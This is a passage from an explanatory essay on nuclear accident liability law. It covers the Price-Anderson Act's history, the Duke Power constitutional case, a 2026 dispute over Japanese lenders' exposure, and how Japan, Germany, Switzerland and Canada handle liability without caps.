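Costs were rising quickly by the early 1970s. Between 1972 and 1976 the cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 136 percent, while general construction prices rose by 49 percent. In the late 1960s the main problem was that the industry could not keep up with orders. Skilled workers and reactor vessels were scarce, and the AEC's staff could not process applications fast enough. Montgomery and Quirk argue that after 1970 the larger cause was stricter safety and environmental rules, along with the groups that used licensing hearings to press for them. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all the environmental effects of a plant before licensing it. Applications for construction permits filed in 1970 took more than three years on average.

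Growth in American energy consumption then fell from 7 percent a year to between 1 and 2 percent, according to the *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development*. Utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered, and nuclear plants were the obvious ones to postpone because they cost the most and took the longest to build. Some utilities also could not raise the money because state regulators had refused to let them charge more. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* reports that utilities put off about half of all their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974.

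Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975. Doubts about the liability law may have contributed, because its first extension would end in August 1977 and a utility that ordered a reactor in 1974 might not have had its permit by then. But orders stayed low after Congress renewed the Act at the end of 1975, with only nine in the next three years. The 1977 ruling against the Act in the Duke Power case came too late to explain the fall.

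US utilities had already stopped ordering reactors when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. They had placed their last order in 1978 and cancelled 53 reactors. The accident made unfinished plants much more expensive. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites research showing that reactors under construction at the time and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. By 1995 utilities had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ordered.

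### Operators replace the taxpayer

In 1975 Congress introduced retrospective premiums, initially up to $5 million per reactor, so the government's share of the $560 million would shrink as the number of reactors grew. By November 1982 the 80 licensed reactors could together owe $400 million, and private insurers were offering $160 million. This covered the full $560 million, so the federal indemnity for large reactors ended.

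The cap remained, but from then on it rose by $5 million with each additional reactor. In 1988 Congress raised the premium to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the cap to about $7 billion. In 2005 Congress raised the premium to $95.8 million, which has risen with inflation since.

Vendors had told Jersey Central in 1963 that government indemnity was indispensable, yet the industry carried on without it. Between 1983 and 1990 another 39 reactors received full-power licences without federal indemnity. Operators had already spent billions of dollars on these plants and would have been very reluctant to abandon them, so their decision to continue is better evidence of what it takes to run a reactor than of what it takes to order one. Still, the industry could evidently replace federal money, at least once there were enough operators to share the cost of an accident.

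Nobody has tested the cap in the same way. Congress could have kept the retrospective premiums and removed the cap, but it did not. Each operator's payment for an accident elsewhere would still have had a limit, and the company that caused the accident would have owed the rest. Suppliers had argued specifically for a ceiling in 1975. The industry gave up the government's money but kept the cap, which suggests that it valued the cap more. But it had stopped ordering reactors by then, so its preference is weak evidence on whether the cap was necessary for growth.

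### The lapse and the few plants since

The gap in the authority to cover new plants between the end of 2003 and August 2005 is a weak test, because utilities had ordered no reactors in the previous 25 years either, with the cap in force for nearly all of that time. (The authority had also lapsed for about a year in 1987 and 1988.)

In 2003 companies applied for three early site permits, which settle whether a location is suitable before anyone commits to a reactor. The authority was due to expire that December, but a site permit costs little compared with a plant and creates no risk of an accident. Like the utilities that started building before 1957, these companies could begin planning on the assumption that Congress would act in time.

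After the 2005 renewal, interest in new reactors grew quickly. By early 2012 the NRC had applications for 28 of them, according to Mining Focus (2014). The cap alone cannot explain this, because the law that renewed Price-Anderson also offered loan guarantees and tax credits for new plants. Utilities began building only four. The owners of two reactors at the Summer site in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017. The other two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion. Pielke puts this at about $15,700 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $900 for a new gas plant. With a gap that large, accident liability was unlikely to be the deciding factor for many utilities.

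The 2024 renewal extended the law for forty years, but companies still want federal help paying for construction. In June 2026 the Department of Energy offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans for new plants and the factories that supply them, as the Japan Herald's *US backs new nuclear reactors with $17.5 billion loan plan* reported.

### The Japanese lenders

Liability became a practical obstacle again in 2026. In March, President Trump and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that GE Vernova and Hitachi would build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama for up to $40 billion. The money would come from a $550 billion investment fund Japan had agreed to in a trade deal, according to Mint's *Donald Trump, Japan's Takaichi announce $40 billion US nuclear reactor project*.

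By July the project was stuck. The *Financial Times* reported on July 23 that Japanese officials feared Japanese lenders might be liable for a meltdown in the United States. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed the story in *核災責任誰扛？* ("Who bears responsibility for a nuclear disaster?"). The lenders include the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation. The US Commerce Department had promised verbally that they would owe nothing, and said that Japan would only finance the plants, which the US government would own outright. But the promise was not in a binding document, and people familiar with the talks thought that writing one could take months or even years.

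The Act already gave the lenders a good deal of protection on paper, because its cover and its cap would extend to any lender that a court held liable. But the cap did not stop victims from suing them. The lenders were used to being protected from such claims, because Japanese law makes the operator alone liable, though it sets no limit on what the operator owes. They wanted a written guarantee that nobody could hold them liable.

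The story rests on unnamed sources, who also described other problems with the investment fund, including Japanese companies that refused to lead American projects. Two gas power plants announced at the same time as the reactors are still a useful comparison. The United States had already asked Japan to release money for the gas plants, while Japanese negotiators insisted on settling liability before they would accept any such request for the reactors.

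## The Duke Power case, 1973 to 1978

In 1973 opponents of two nuclear plants near Charlotte, North Carolina, asked a federal court to declare the Price-Anderson Act unconstitutional. The plaintiffs were the Carolina Environmental Study Group, a local labor union and 40 people who lived nearby. They sued Duke Power, which was building the plants, and the federal regulator, which had become the NRC by the time of the hearing.

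The McGuire plant, on Lake Norman, had two reactors of about 1,180 megawatts each and reportedly cost about a billion dollars. It was nearly finished when Judge McMillan ruled in March 1977, but Duke had only begun the other plant, Catawba, on Lake Wylie in South Carolina. About one and a half million people lived within 50 miles of each plant.

### Why the judge had to ask what caused the plants

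Federal courts rule on whether a law is valid only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must show an injury that the challenged law or conduct caused and that winning the case would probably remove. The neighbours' main complaint was that the cap would leave them uncompensated after a catastrophe. No catastrophe had happened, so a court might well consider this injury too uncertain.

The neighbours could also point to smaller injuries that were sure to follow once the reactors ran. The plants would release small amounts of radiation and discharge heat into lakes where people swam and fished. McMillan expected large areas of water to reach 95 degrees Fahrenheit in hot weather. Because the plants would cause these injuries, rather than the liability cap itself, the neighbours had to prove that the Act was a "but for" cause of the plants, meaning that Duke would not have built or run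 them without it.

The case reversed the usual roles. Opponents of nuclear power had to argue that the Price-Anderson Act was indispensable to it, while the company and the regulator, who wanted to keep the Act, disputed the link. According to the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), Duke's general counsel, Steve Griffith, said that if any law was the "but for" cause, it was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which had let private companies own reactors. William Schultz, the neighbours' lawyer, said that without the limit on liability "we would not have nuclear power".

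Duke's position was awkward but consistent. To defend the Act, it had to show only that Congress had good reason to think a cap would encourage construction, which could be true even if Duke would have built these plants without one. But it was hard for Duke to argue this, because the best evidence against it came from Duke and the rest of the industry.

### What the industry had told Congress

McMillan held a four-day hearing in September and October 1976, including a tour of McGuire. Most of the evidence concerned the chance of a serious accident. On causation he relied mainly on what companies had told Congress in 1956 and 1957, and again in 1974 and 1975, when the Act was up for renewal. He reprinted most of the later statements at length, and they varied a good deal in how firm they were.

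| Who | Role | What they expected if the Act lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Edison Electric Institute | Association of electric utilities | Some vendors might refuse to go ahead, though this was "not yet clear" |
| Babcock & Wilcox | Reactor vendor | Might have to reconsider its place in the industry |
| Bechtel | Builder of nuclear plants | Small suppliers would leave; some utilities might think new plants imprudent |
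| Ingersoll-Rand | Component maker | Would withdraw unless it had a "finite limit of liability" |
| Fred R. Rippy, Inc. | Maker of very small parts for Babcock & Wilcox | Would probably stop bidding, because it could not get insurance |
| Duke Power | Utility | Suppliers and investors might pull out or charge more |

The firmest statements came from suppliers with the least to gain from nuclear work. A company that sells pumps or valves earns a little from each plant, but without the Act victims could sue it for as much as they could sue the utility. Even a very small risk is therefore a sensible reason for it to leave the business. Fred Rippy told Congress that, as far as his firm knew, it was the only supplier of its parts, so losing even a tiny company could have delayed a reactor.

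Some suppliers were already seeking protection in case the Price-Anderson Act was not renewed in time. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, which was considering a second reactor, had found that manufacturers and engineering firms wanted the right to cancel if that happened. Babcock & Wilcox had added protective clauses to its new proposals.

Hubert Nexon, who spoke for the Edison Electric Institute, said that in 1957 no utility would have undertaken a nuclear plant without the Act. But private plants were already under construction that year. He was much more careful about 1975, saying that utilities could not decide alone because they needed vendors, engineers and investors who might see the risk differently.

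Duke made the same argument in a letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The company had three reactors running, four under construction and applications in for six more. It considered the risk to the public infinitesimal but said it needed the Act "because of risks as perceived by others". One major supplier wanted a contract that would end if the Act no longer covered the plant, with Duke paying all the supplier's costs plus a reasonable profit. Another, which made medium-sized equipment that few other firms sold, had said it would leave the nuclear market. Duke warned that losing this supplier would reduce competition and raise electricity rates. Some of Duke's argument is therefore that prices would rise, which is a weaker claim than that nobody would build nuclear plants.

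The Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's trade association, was lobbying for renewal of the Act, but it acknowledged in a discussion paper that some utilities had indicated they would keep ordering reactors without the Act if they could afford to. The association had no reason to invent this, so the statement deserves more weight than the warnings around it.

At the 1976 hearing, W. S. Lee, a Duke vice president, said the company "would attempt to" proceed without the Act. He would recommend going ahead, but he saw two obstacles. Duke had to raise money from thousands of investors who could not be expected to study reactor safety, and it had to buy from hundreds of suppliers, some of whom sold bolts or wires without knowing where they would end up. Several firms had told him that they would not supply the nuclear programme without the Act. He said he would have to see how many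 suppliers withdrew before he made his recommendation.

Nearly all of this is evidence that suppliers needed protection, and channeling all liability to the operator could have protected them without a cap. Of the companies McMillan quoted, only Ingersoll-Rand explicitly asked for a limit, and it did not mind whether the public or the private sector provided it. The case for capping the utility's own liability rested on investors, and the witnesses were vaguest about them. Nexon said it was not at all clear how expiry would affect utilities' ability to raise capital.

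### What McMillan found

McMillan found "a substantial likelihood" that Duke would not be able to complete and keep operating McGuire and Catawba "but for the protection provided by the Price-Anderson Act". Elsewhere in the ruling he wrote, more strongly, that the plants would not be under construction without the Act's guarantee of limited liability.

His reasoning supports a weaker claim. He accepted that someone might have provided insurance or indemnity in another way, but thought this irrelevant because the Act was what in fact protected Duke's stockholders. He concluded that without the Act, either the plants would not exist or the neighbours would have some other guarantee of being paid for their losses. The neighbours would be better off either way, which was enough for standing. But this leaves open the possibility that the same reactors would have been built under a different scheme.

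McMillan struck down the cap partly because he thought it was unnecessary. He wrote that Congress could have required every company building or operating reactors to contribute to a pool, or paid victims from the Treasury. He held that the Act denied equal protection by placing the cost of a national benefit on people who happened to live downwind. Because he thought there were alternatives to the cap, his finding doesn't prove that reactors needed one.

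McMillan also held that the Act violated due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary loss of life or property, because the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible damage. In 1975 the NRC had published its Reactor Safety Study, which estimated that the worst accident would cause about $14 billion of property damage, 25 times the cap, and had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per reactor-year. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified for the neighbours, thought the study understated the chance of a core melt by a factor of about ten. McMillan declined to choose between the two estimates, but he found that an accident costing more than the cap was a real possibility. He also thought the cap would make companies less careful, though he conceded that a core melt would devastate the finances of even a utility as large as Duke.

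Duke and the government argued that, in return for the cap, companies had to waive their defences and victims would have money available quickly. McMillan was unconvinced. North Carolina's courts already imposed strict liability for blasting, and he expected them to treat reactors the same way. Payments above 15 percent of the limit, or $84 million, needed a judge's approval, and claims for slow-developing illnesses could delay the rest for decades. The cap applied even if a company had caused the accident deliberately. Neighbours could not insure their homes against radiation.

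### The Supreme Court's answer

Duke and the NRC appealed directly to the U.S. Supreme Court, which reversed McMillan in June 1978. All nine justices agreed that his ruling should not stand, but only six supported Chief Justice Burger's opinion upholding the Act.

Burger agreed that the neighbours had standing. The heat and the radiation were sufficient injuries, so he did not have to decide whether fear of an accident was one too. He called causation more difficult. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous", meaning that the reviewing judges are firmly convinced of a mistake. Burger noted that large utilities and producers had become "somewhat more equivocal" about renewal by 1975, but smaller suppliers, architects and engineers still considered it critical. He saw no clear mistake and considered himself bound to accept the finding, without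 independently concluding that Duke's plants needed the Act.

Burger dealt only briefly with the argument that the government would otherwise have built the reactors itself and warmed the same lakes. He said that private companies were in fact running the plants, and that plaintiffs did not have to disprove hypothetical alternatives. Hardly anyone could sue if that were required, but anyone asking whether the cap was necessary has to consider those alternatives.

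On the constitutional question, Burger treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. He wrote that the record "fully supports the need" for a limit on liability to encourage private companies, and that he did not understand the neighbours or McMillan to disagree, though both had, at least in part. At oral argument, Schultz told the justices that they need not assume the limit was necessary. When one of them replied, "You just told us it was," Schultz explained that the industry needed some protection, but not this system. He said the government could take on the liability, or each reactor owner could owe $50 million or $100 million after an accident. Burger dismissed speculation about other arrangements as not pertinent.

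Burger admitted that $560 million was arbitrary but thought that any figure would be. Experts considered an accident above the limit extremely unlikely, and since 1975 the statute had committed Congress to act if one happened. He also thought the guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility or component maker that might run out of money. Schultz had partly answered this point at oral argument, saying that Duke was worth close to $560 million but that the Act also protected Westinghouse, which made the reactors and had billions of dollars in assets.

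Burger rejected McMillan's view that the cap encouraged carelessness. He reasoned that the Act did not relax the licensing process, and that after an accident the utility itself would suffer "perhaps the largest damages" and might go bankrupt. The licensing argument depends on how well the regulator does its job. The bankruptcy argument is reasonable for Duke but much weaker for Westinghouse or a valve maker, whose factories would be unharmed. The bankruptcy argument also makes the cap look less necessary for utilities. A core melt could ruin their shareholders even with the cap, so removing it would have added little to their risk.

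The Court did not decide whether people with losses above the cap could claim compensation under the Constitution's requirement that the government pay for private property it takes. If they could, taxpayers would bear part of the unlimited indemnity that the AEC had proposed in 1956.

Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that he would have dismissed the suit. He was willing to assume that the plants would not exist without the Act, but he saw no relationship between the injury and the law under attack "apart from a 'but for' connection in the loosest sense". He did not think an interest in the temperature of a lake should entitle anyone to challenge a limit on damages for an accident that had not happened. Justice William Rehnquist had raised a similar worry at the argument, asking whether a man who disliked having a doctor's office across the street could challenge a cap on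 malpractice damages, on the theory that the doctor could not otherwise afford to practise. Schultz said that a court would have the power to hear the case but might have good reasons not to.

### What the finding is worth

The finding has an official standing that the testimony behind it lacks, but the trial did not test that testimony well because neither side really wanted to discredit it. The neighbours needed the companies' warnings to be true, so they submitted the 1956 and 1957 testimony as their own exhibit. Duke would have benefited on standing if the warnings were exaggerated, but it could hardly say that its industry, and its own letter, had misled Congress. Lee's careful answer, that Duke would try to build without the Act but that the Act was still useful, suited the company on both issues.

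The justices also had a reason not to examine standing too closely. Without it, the Court could not have ruled on whether the Act was valid, and Burger said that delay would frustrate the Act's aim of removing doubts about liability. Rehnquist wrote that he understood the wish to settle the matter but thought the Court had ignored the limits on its jurisdiction. An Environmental Law Reporter commentary that August, *Supreme Court Jumps Standing Hurdles to Uphold Price-Anderson Act* (1978), made the same complaint in its title.

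The legal standards in the case also required less than proof, so a claim could meet all of them and still be false. McMillan had to find only a substantial likelihood, Burger had to find only that there was no clear error in McMillan's finding, and Congress needed only a rational basis for the law.

The companies' warnings in 1975 also mostly concerned new projects that might not get a construction permit before the Act expired in August 1977, whereas Duke was already building McGuire and Catawba. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Duke had spent $900 million on McGuire and needed another $100 million to finish a plant worth $1 billion. Stopping would have saved $100 million but given up the plant, so it would have made sense only if the risk of unlimited claims looked worse than a certain loss of $900 million. The finding is more believable for Catawba, where Duke still had most of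 the equipment to buy.

The case also accidentally tested whether companies would carry on without a secure cap. A federal court had declared the cap unconstitutional, and almost fifteen months passed between McMillan's ruling and the Supreme Court's. Duke was still building both plants when the justices ruled, and Griffith told them in March 1978 that 62 reactors were operating in the United States. The companies probably expected to win the appeal, McMillan had not ordered anyone to stop, and the insurance and federal indemnity were still in place. But operators kept running the reactors even though an accident at any of them could have led to claims with no certain ceiling.

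## Japan, Germany and Canada without a cap

Japan has never capped a nuclear plant operator's liability for an accident. In 2012 it had 50 working reactors, more than any country except the United States and France, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Japan's Compensation System for Nuclear Damage* (2012). A country can therefore build reactors without a liability cap.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), wrongly list Japan among the countries with caps and conclude that every country using nuclear power has one. They may have mistaken the amount of cover that Japanese operators must arrange for a limit on what they owe.

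### Japan makes one company liable

Japan's *Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage* became law on 17 June 1961 (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024). Its declared purposes, like those of the Price-Anderson Act, were to protect victims and help the industry develop. It makes the operator strictly liable for damage caused by running a reactor, unless the cause was an insurrection or "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character". It sets no limit on the operator's liability.

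The next section of the Act makes only the operator liable. Unlike in the United States, a victim has no claim against a vendor such as Westinghouse, even if a faulty Westinghouse part caused the accident. The operator can recover its costs from a supplier only if the supplier did the damage deliberately or agreed in a contract to pay. A vendor could therefore avoid paying for accidental damage by refusing such a contract.

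This mattered because Japan at first bought its reactors abroad. A British company supplied the first commercial one, at Tokai, and General Electric and Westinghouse supplied the first large light-water reactors. The two American vendors had told Congress in 1957 that they could not go ahead without protection from liability, and they probably wanted at least as much when selling to a foreign customer. *Economic Management of Future Nuclear Accidents* claims that large companies would refuse to deliver if they could be held liable, because they would face high insurance costs or the risk of bankruptcy. The Japanese law removed that risk for suppliers without capping the customer's liability.

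The protection was binding only in Japanese courts, because Japan had not joined any of the international treaties on nuclear liability by 2012. If radiation crossed a border and victims sued abroad, the foreign court would decide which country's law applied. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the reactors even though most of their property was in the United States and they could not be certain that an American court would follow the Japanese statute.

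Japan also began construction before its liability law was ready, as had happened at Dresden. It started building a small demonstration reactor in 1960, while officials were still discussing who should pay for an accident, and the reactor ran from March 1963. This is weak evidence that builders would have built without a special law, because they could foresee one.

### The public money behind Japan's operators

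A Japanese operator must arrange cover before it runs a reactor. Since 2010 the required amount for any large plant has been ¥120 billion per site, double the earlier figure. Private insurers provide most of this cover, but they exclude earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, damage from normal operation and claims made more than ten years after an accident. The government indemnifies operators against these for the same amount, in return for an annual fee.

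Until 2012 the fee was 0.03 percent of the sum covered, or ¥36 million a year for each site. Ignoring administrative costs, the government would break even at that rate with one full payment about every 3,300 years of a site's operation. After paying for Fukushima, it raised the fee to 0.2 percent, which lowered the break-even rate to one full payment every 500 years.

Under the Act, the government "shall give" the operator the aid it needs for damage beyond the required cover, provided that the government considers the aid necessary to the purposes of the Act and the Diet, Japan's parliament, approves it. Three Japanese specialists writing for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency described this as a discretionary power, but added that governments had told the Diet they would use it whenever needed.

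The Japanese government used its power to aid the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), after the Fukushima accident of 2011. By late October 2012 compensation payments had reached about ¥1.33 trillion, eleven times the required cover. A new corporation, half owned by the state, was financing TEPCO and had become its controlling shareholder.

Japan does cap liability for one kind of operator, that of a foreign nuclear-powered ship entering Japanese waters. The two governments agree the cap, which must be at least ¥36 billion. The same Act excludes foreign ships from state aid, which Japanese operators have the prospect of receiving because their liability is unlimited. The drafters seem to have treated a cap and a rescue as alternatives.

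The public support also has an expiry date, like the authority to cover new American plants. Under the Act as amended in 2009, the government's indemnity and aid applied only to activities that began by the end of 2019, while the operator's unlimited liability had no end date. If the Diet had let the support lapse, the owner of a new reactor would have borne unlimited liability alone, and it is untested whether a Japanese utility would build on those terms.

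### Germany and Switzerland give up their caps

West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 capped operators' liability, and parliament removed the cap in 1985. By then the country had a large nuclear industry, and utilities had ordered all of its reactors while the cap was in force.

Five large commercial plants were still unfinished in 1985: Brokdorf, Mülheim-Kärlich, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2. Their owners completed all five, which began supplying power between 1986 and early 1989. Companies with operating reactors kept them running. At the end of 1993, the operator of Emsland was buying 400 tonnes of British-supplied uranium, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994), so it evidently planned to stay in the business.

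Like Duke's decision to finish McGuire, these decisions are better evidence about whether companies will operate reactors without a cap than about whether they will order new ones. Work on the three newest plants had started in 1982, and their owners had already spent heavily by the time the law changed.

No German utility began another reactor after 1985, but this can't be attributed to the missing cap. No new project had started since 1982, even with the cap in place, and the Chernobyl accident turned much of the public against nuclear power in 1986. The German case rules out the claim that operators would shut their plants if they lost the cap, but it provides little evidence of how the industry would have grown without one.

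Switzerland is a similar but smaller case. A law that took effect at the start of 1984 made operators' liability unlimited. The country's fifth and last reactor, at Leibstadt, began supplying power a few months later, after about ten years of construction.

### Canada's cap arrives late

Canada's Parliament passed the Nuclear Liability Act in 1970, but it did not take effect until 1976. In the meantime Ontario Hydro, the province's publicly owned electric utility, started up four large reactors at Pickering, on the edge of Toronto. The plant ran for about five years with no liability cap in force.

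When the Act took effect, it made the operator strictly and exclusively liable, required it to carry insurance and limited its liability to C$75 million. Parliament could authorise more money for victims but did not have to.

Canada had no liability cap in force before 1976, but those years are a limited test of whether the industry needed one. Ontario Hydro knew that Parliament had already passed an Act capping liability, and the federal government had given companies indemnities before that. A judge later credited both the indemnities and the Act with making the industry possible.

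Suppliers seem to have demanded the law. *Top court to rule on nuclear industry law* (1989), a newspaper article republished by Energy Probe, reports that firms making parts for nuclear plants refused to sell to operators without immunity from lawsuits, and that their insistence led Ottawa to pass the Act. Energy Probe was suing to have the Act struck down, so it had no obvious interest in making the industry's demands sound reasonable. The government gave much the same account in court.

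### Energy Probe v. Canada

Energy Probe (an environmental group), the City of Toronto and several individuals sued the federal government in March 1987. They challenged the C$75 million limit, the ten-year deadline for claims and the immunity of suppliers. The government argued that the case should not go to trial, but in 1989 Ontario's appeal court let it continue. Energy Probe's *Path cleared for test of nuclear liability law* (1989) reports that the court found "some chance" that the plaintiffs could prove their allegations.

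The trial began in October 1993, and 24 Canadian and foreign experts testified over about two months. An official in the federal energy department, with help from a government lawyer, wrote the fullest account for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, so it is the winning side's version.

The plaintiffs argued that the Act artificially lowered the cost of nuclear power, because operators did not have to pay for the full risk, and that utilities would therefore build too many reactors. They also argued that an operator with limited liability would take less care. Heyes and Liston-Heyes later made the same two predictions about caps in general.

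Energy Probe's claim about building too many reactors resembles the argument made by Duke Power's opponents in North Carolina, but it is easier to defend. Energy Probe needed to show only that Canada would have more nuclear power with the Act than without it, not that any particular plant depended on the Act. Even a modest subsidy could have that effect without being necessary to the industry.

The government had a constitutional reason to insist that the Act promoted nuclear power. In Canada the provinces control property and civil rights, which normally include the law of damages. To defend a federal statute on liability, the government argued that the Act served to develop atomic energy, a matter of national concern. It called the channeling provisions "absolutely necessary", saying that contractors and suppliers would be unwilling to take part without them. This argument supports protecting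 suppliers, but it doesn't explain why the operator's own liability had to be capped at C$75 million.

Justice Blenus Wright dismissed the suit on March 23, 1994. He accepted that the Act's main purpose was to assist nuclear development and wrote that the industry "would not exist today" without the Act "and the indemnities which preceded it".

Wright's finding covers a whole industry, while Judge McMillan's covered two plants. But Wright was deciding which level of government could pass the Act, which depended on the Act's purpose rather than on what would have happened without it. Nobody at the trial had much reason to argue that Canada would have built the same reactors anyway, because the plaintiffs were complaining that the Act had encouraged them and the government was relying on that encouragement for its jurisdiction. Wright also credited the whole package of indemnities, channeling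 and limits, so his finding isn't evidence for the effect of the cap alone.

Better evidence for the cap came from Charles Bair, a vice president of New Brunswick Power. He said in 1994 that "the statutory cap on liability was a prerequisite" for the utility's decision to build the Point Lepreau reactor, according to Heyes and Liston-Heyes. Few statements by utilities in Canada or the United States are so specific about the cap. However, New Brunswick Power had joined the lawsuit to defend the Act, and Bair was speaking about twenty years after the decision. The utility began building in 1975, a year before the cap took effect, so at most it was counting on a law that Parliament had passed but that was not yet in force.

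### What the trial found about safety

Much of the evidence concerned the plaintiffs' other prediction, that operators with limited liability would be careless. Their technical witnesses criticised emergency planning, earthquake assessments and other safety decisions at Canadian plants, and suggested that the cap was responsible. The government's witnesses replied that licensing, concern for employees and the value of the plant gave operators enough reason to be careful. The regulator's head of reactor licensing and supervision and the chairman of Ontario Hydro testified that the Act had no effect on their decisions about safety.

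Wright asked the plaintiffs for clear examples of decisions that the Act had made less safe. They offered three, involving emergency plans outside the plant, a second emergency shutdown system and an automatic shutdown when the liquid around the fuel channels fell too low. He found none of them convincing.

He also pointed to Germany, where the move to unlimited liability had not changed how utilities approached safety. He used this to reject the claim that caps cause carelessness. But if German operators behaved no differently without a cap, it is harder to believe that the industry had depended on it. The Canadian utilities maintained that liability had no influence on how they ran reactors, while one of them said that liability had determined whether it would build a reactor at all. These claims are also in tension, but both can be true, because a board choosing an investment may worry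 about a ruinous claim that a plant manager never thinks about.

German operators may have carried on as before because they did not believe they would ever have to pay the full amount. If so, the change in the law was smaller than it appeared, and there is no reason to expect it to have affected their safety or their willingness to build. This possibility weakens the German comparison, including as evidence on whether caps were necessary.

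The plaintiffs appealed, but Energy Probe eventually gave up because of the cost. It explained in *The nuclear liability case is over* that the losing side had to pay the winners' legal fees, which had run into millions. Norman Rubin, a researcher for the group, later told Parliament that the case failed largely because its arguments seemed "theoretical and academic" (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). Parliament replaced the old law with the Government of Canada's *Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2015), which took effect in January 2017.

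### Public ownership

The absence of a cap in these countries proves little if something else protected the companies. The most obvious candidate is public ownership, particularly in Canada. In 1989, 20 of the country's 22 reactors were in Ontario, according to Energy Probe's *Nuclear act loopholes under fire* (1989). The province owned Ontario Hydro, which ran nearly all of them, and a federal company, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, designed the reactors. If an accident had cost Ontario Hydro more than it could pay, the province and its electricity customers would have had to pay, and no private shareholder would have lost money.

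A government doesn't need a liability cap to persuade an operator it owns to build. Pickering is therefore more like the plants the US government would have built under the Gore-Holifield bill than like Dresden or Indian Point, and it isn't evidence of how Commonwealth Edison's board would have acted without the Price-Anderson Act.

Even so, public ownership did not remove the demand for liability protection in Canada. The remaining private firms were mostly suppliers, and they insisted on immunity. A public owner can bear the operator's risk itself, but it still has to buy parts from private companies.

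Public ownership also weakens the European evidence, though less. German states and cities held shares in many of the utilities that built reactors, and cantons and cities owned much of the Swiss power industry. The utilities' boards had to consider public as well as private shareholders, and could reasonably expect sympathy from governments that would share the loss.

Japan is the hardest case to explain this way. TEPCO and the other large regional utilities were private companies, and they ordered reactors for decades knowing that the law set no limit on their liability. Private companies evidently can accept unlimited liability, at least where they expect the state to help.

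### Expected rescue and the limits of "unlimited"

An expected government rescue can reassure a company almost as well as a liability cap, but different people bear the loss. In Japan the operator remains liable and the state helps it pay, so victims can collect more than the required cover, while taxpayers or electricity customers pay much of the cost. This is closer to the unlimited indemnity AEC staff proposed in 1956 than to the law Congress passed. The main difference from the staff's proposal is that Japan's government promised help but did not specify an amount.

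Canada's cap worked in a similar way, at least in theory. Wright thought "it would be outrageous" if the government did not compensate victims above C$75 million. In 1997, a Canadian House of Commons committee heard evidence that the federal government was implicitly responsible for paying any excess. *The Public Policy Context for Nuclear Liability in Canada*, a paper from the country's nuclear waste organisation, NWMO, goes further and calls the government the insurer of last resort. The Act allowed Parliament to pay but did not require it to, so victims had a strong expectation of compensation but no right to it.

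In practice, unlimited liability is also limited by the operator's assets. The Japanese specialists noted that if TEPCO had gone bankrupt, accident victims would have ranked equally with its ordinary creditors and behind the holders of its secured bonds. The Act gives victims first claim only on the insurance and indemnity money.

Suppose a utility with unlimited liability has assets worth ¥4 trillion, owes ¥3 trillion on secured bonds and carries ¥120 billion of liability cover. An accident does ¥5 trillion of damage, and the state refuses to help. The law entitles victims to the full ¥5 trillion, but they can collect only the ¥120 billion of cover and at most ¥1 trillion from the company after it repays the bondholders. They get no more than ¥1.12 trillion in total, and less if other creditors also have claims.

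A cap of ¥1.12 trillion would have made no difference to this utility's owners, who lose everything with or without it, but a cap of ¥120 billion would have saved them up to ¥1 trillion. A company's gain from a cap therefore depends on how much of its own money it could lose, which can be a small part of the damage from a large accident.

Under unlimited liability, a Japanese utility that caused a major accident could still lose the whole company, a risk American executives said they could not accept. Either Japanese boards were willing to take that risk or they thought the government would not let the company fail, and the record does not show which. An American company in 1957 could not have been so confident of a rescue, since the Joint Committee had refused to promise unlimited help.

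### What the four countries shared with the United States

Japan, Germany, Switzerland and Canada all protected suppliers, as the United States did. The four countries made the operator alone liable, while American law channeled only the cost to the operator. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Liability* summarises an early Harvard study, which argued that this arrangement would keep costs down, avoid litigation and encourage investment. The study also foresaw that victims might otherwise sue suppliers, who had more money than the operators.

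These countries also all required operators to arrange liability cover before running a reactor, though some did not cap liability. Japan and Canada backed operators with public money, as the United States did until 1982, in forms ranging from a fixed indemnity to a general promise of aid.

Governments made the same choice in treaties, keeping the protection for suppliers but deciding that they could manage without a ceiling on liability. The main agreements, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, require insurance and make the operator exclusively liable, but they only "allow" limits, according to the energy researchers Froggatt and Carroll. The Paris Convention originally set a maximum, but an amendment agreed in 2004 deleted it.

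A critic of the Canadian law told a Canadian Senate committee that the companies that design, supply and operate reactors, like anti-nuclear groups, would not accept the off-site risk of a catastrophic accident. This is a fair description of the suppliers but less fair to the Japanese utilities, which accepted the risk in law, though they had good reason to hope that someone else would bear most of it.

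The foreign record therefore shows that a country can have a large nuclear industry without a liability cap, and that private operators will sometimes build without one. Private American utilities in 1957, which had no rescue to count on, may still have needed either a cap or an unlimited indemnity. The record also provides no evidence that vendors would have sold reactors without protection, because none of these countries asked them to. India did, in a 2010 law that left suppliers partly exposed to liability.

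## India, 2010 to 2025

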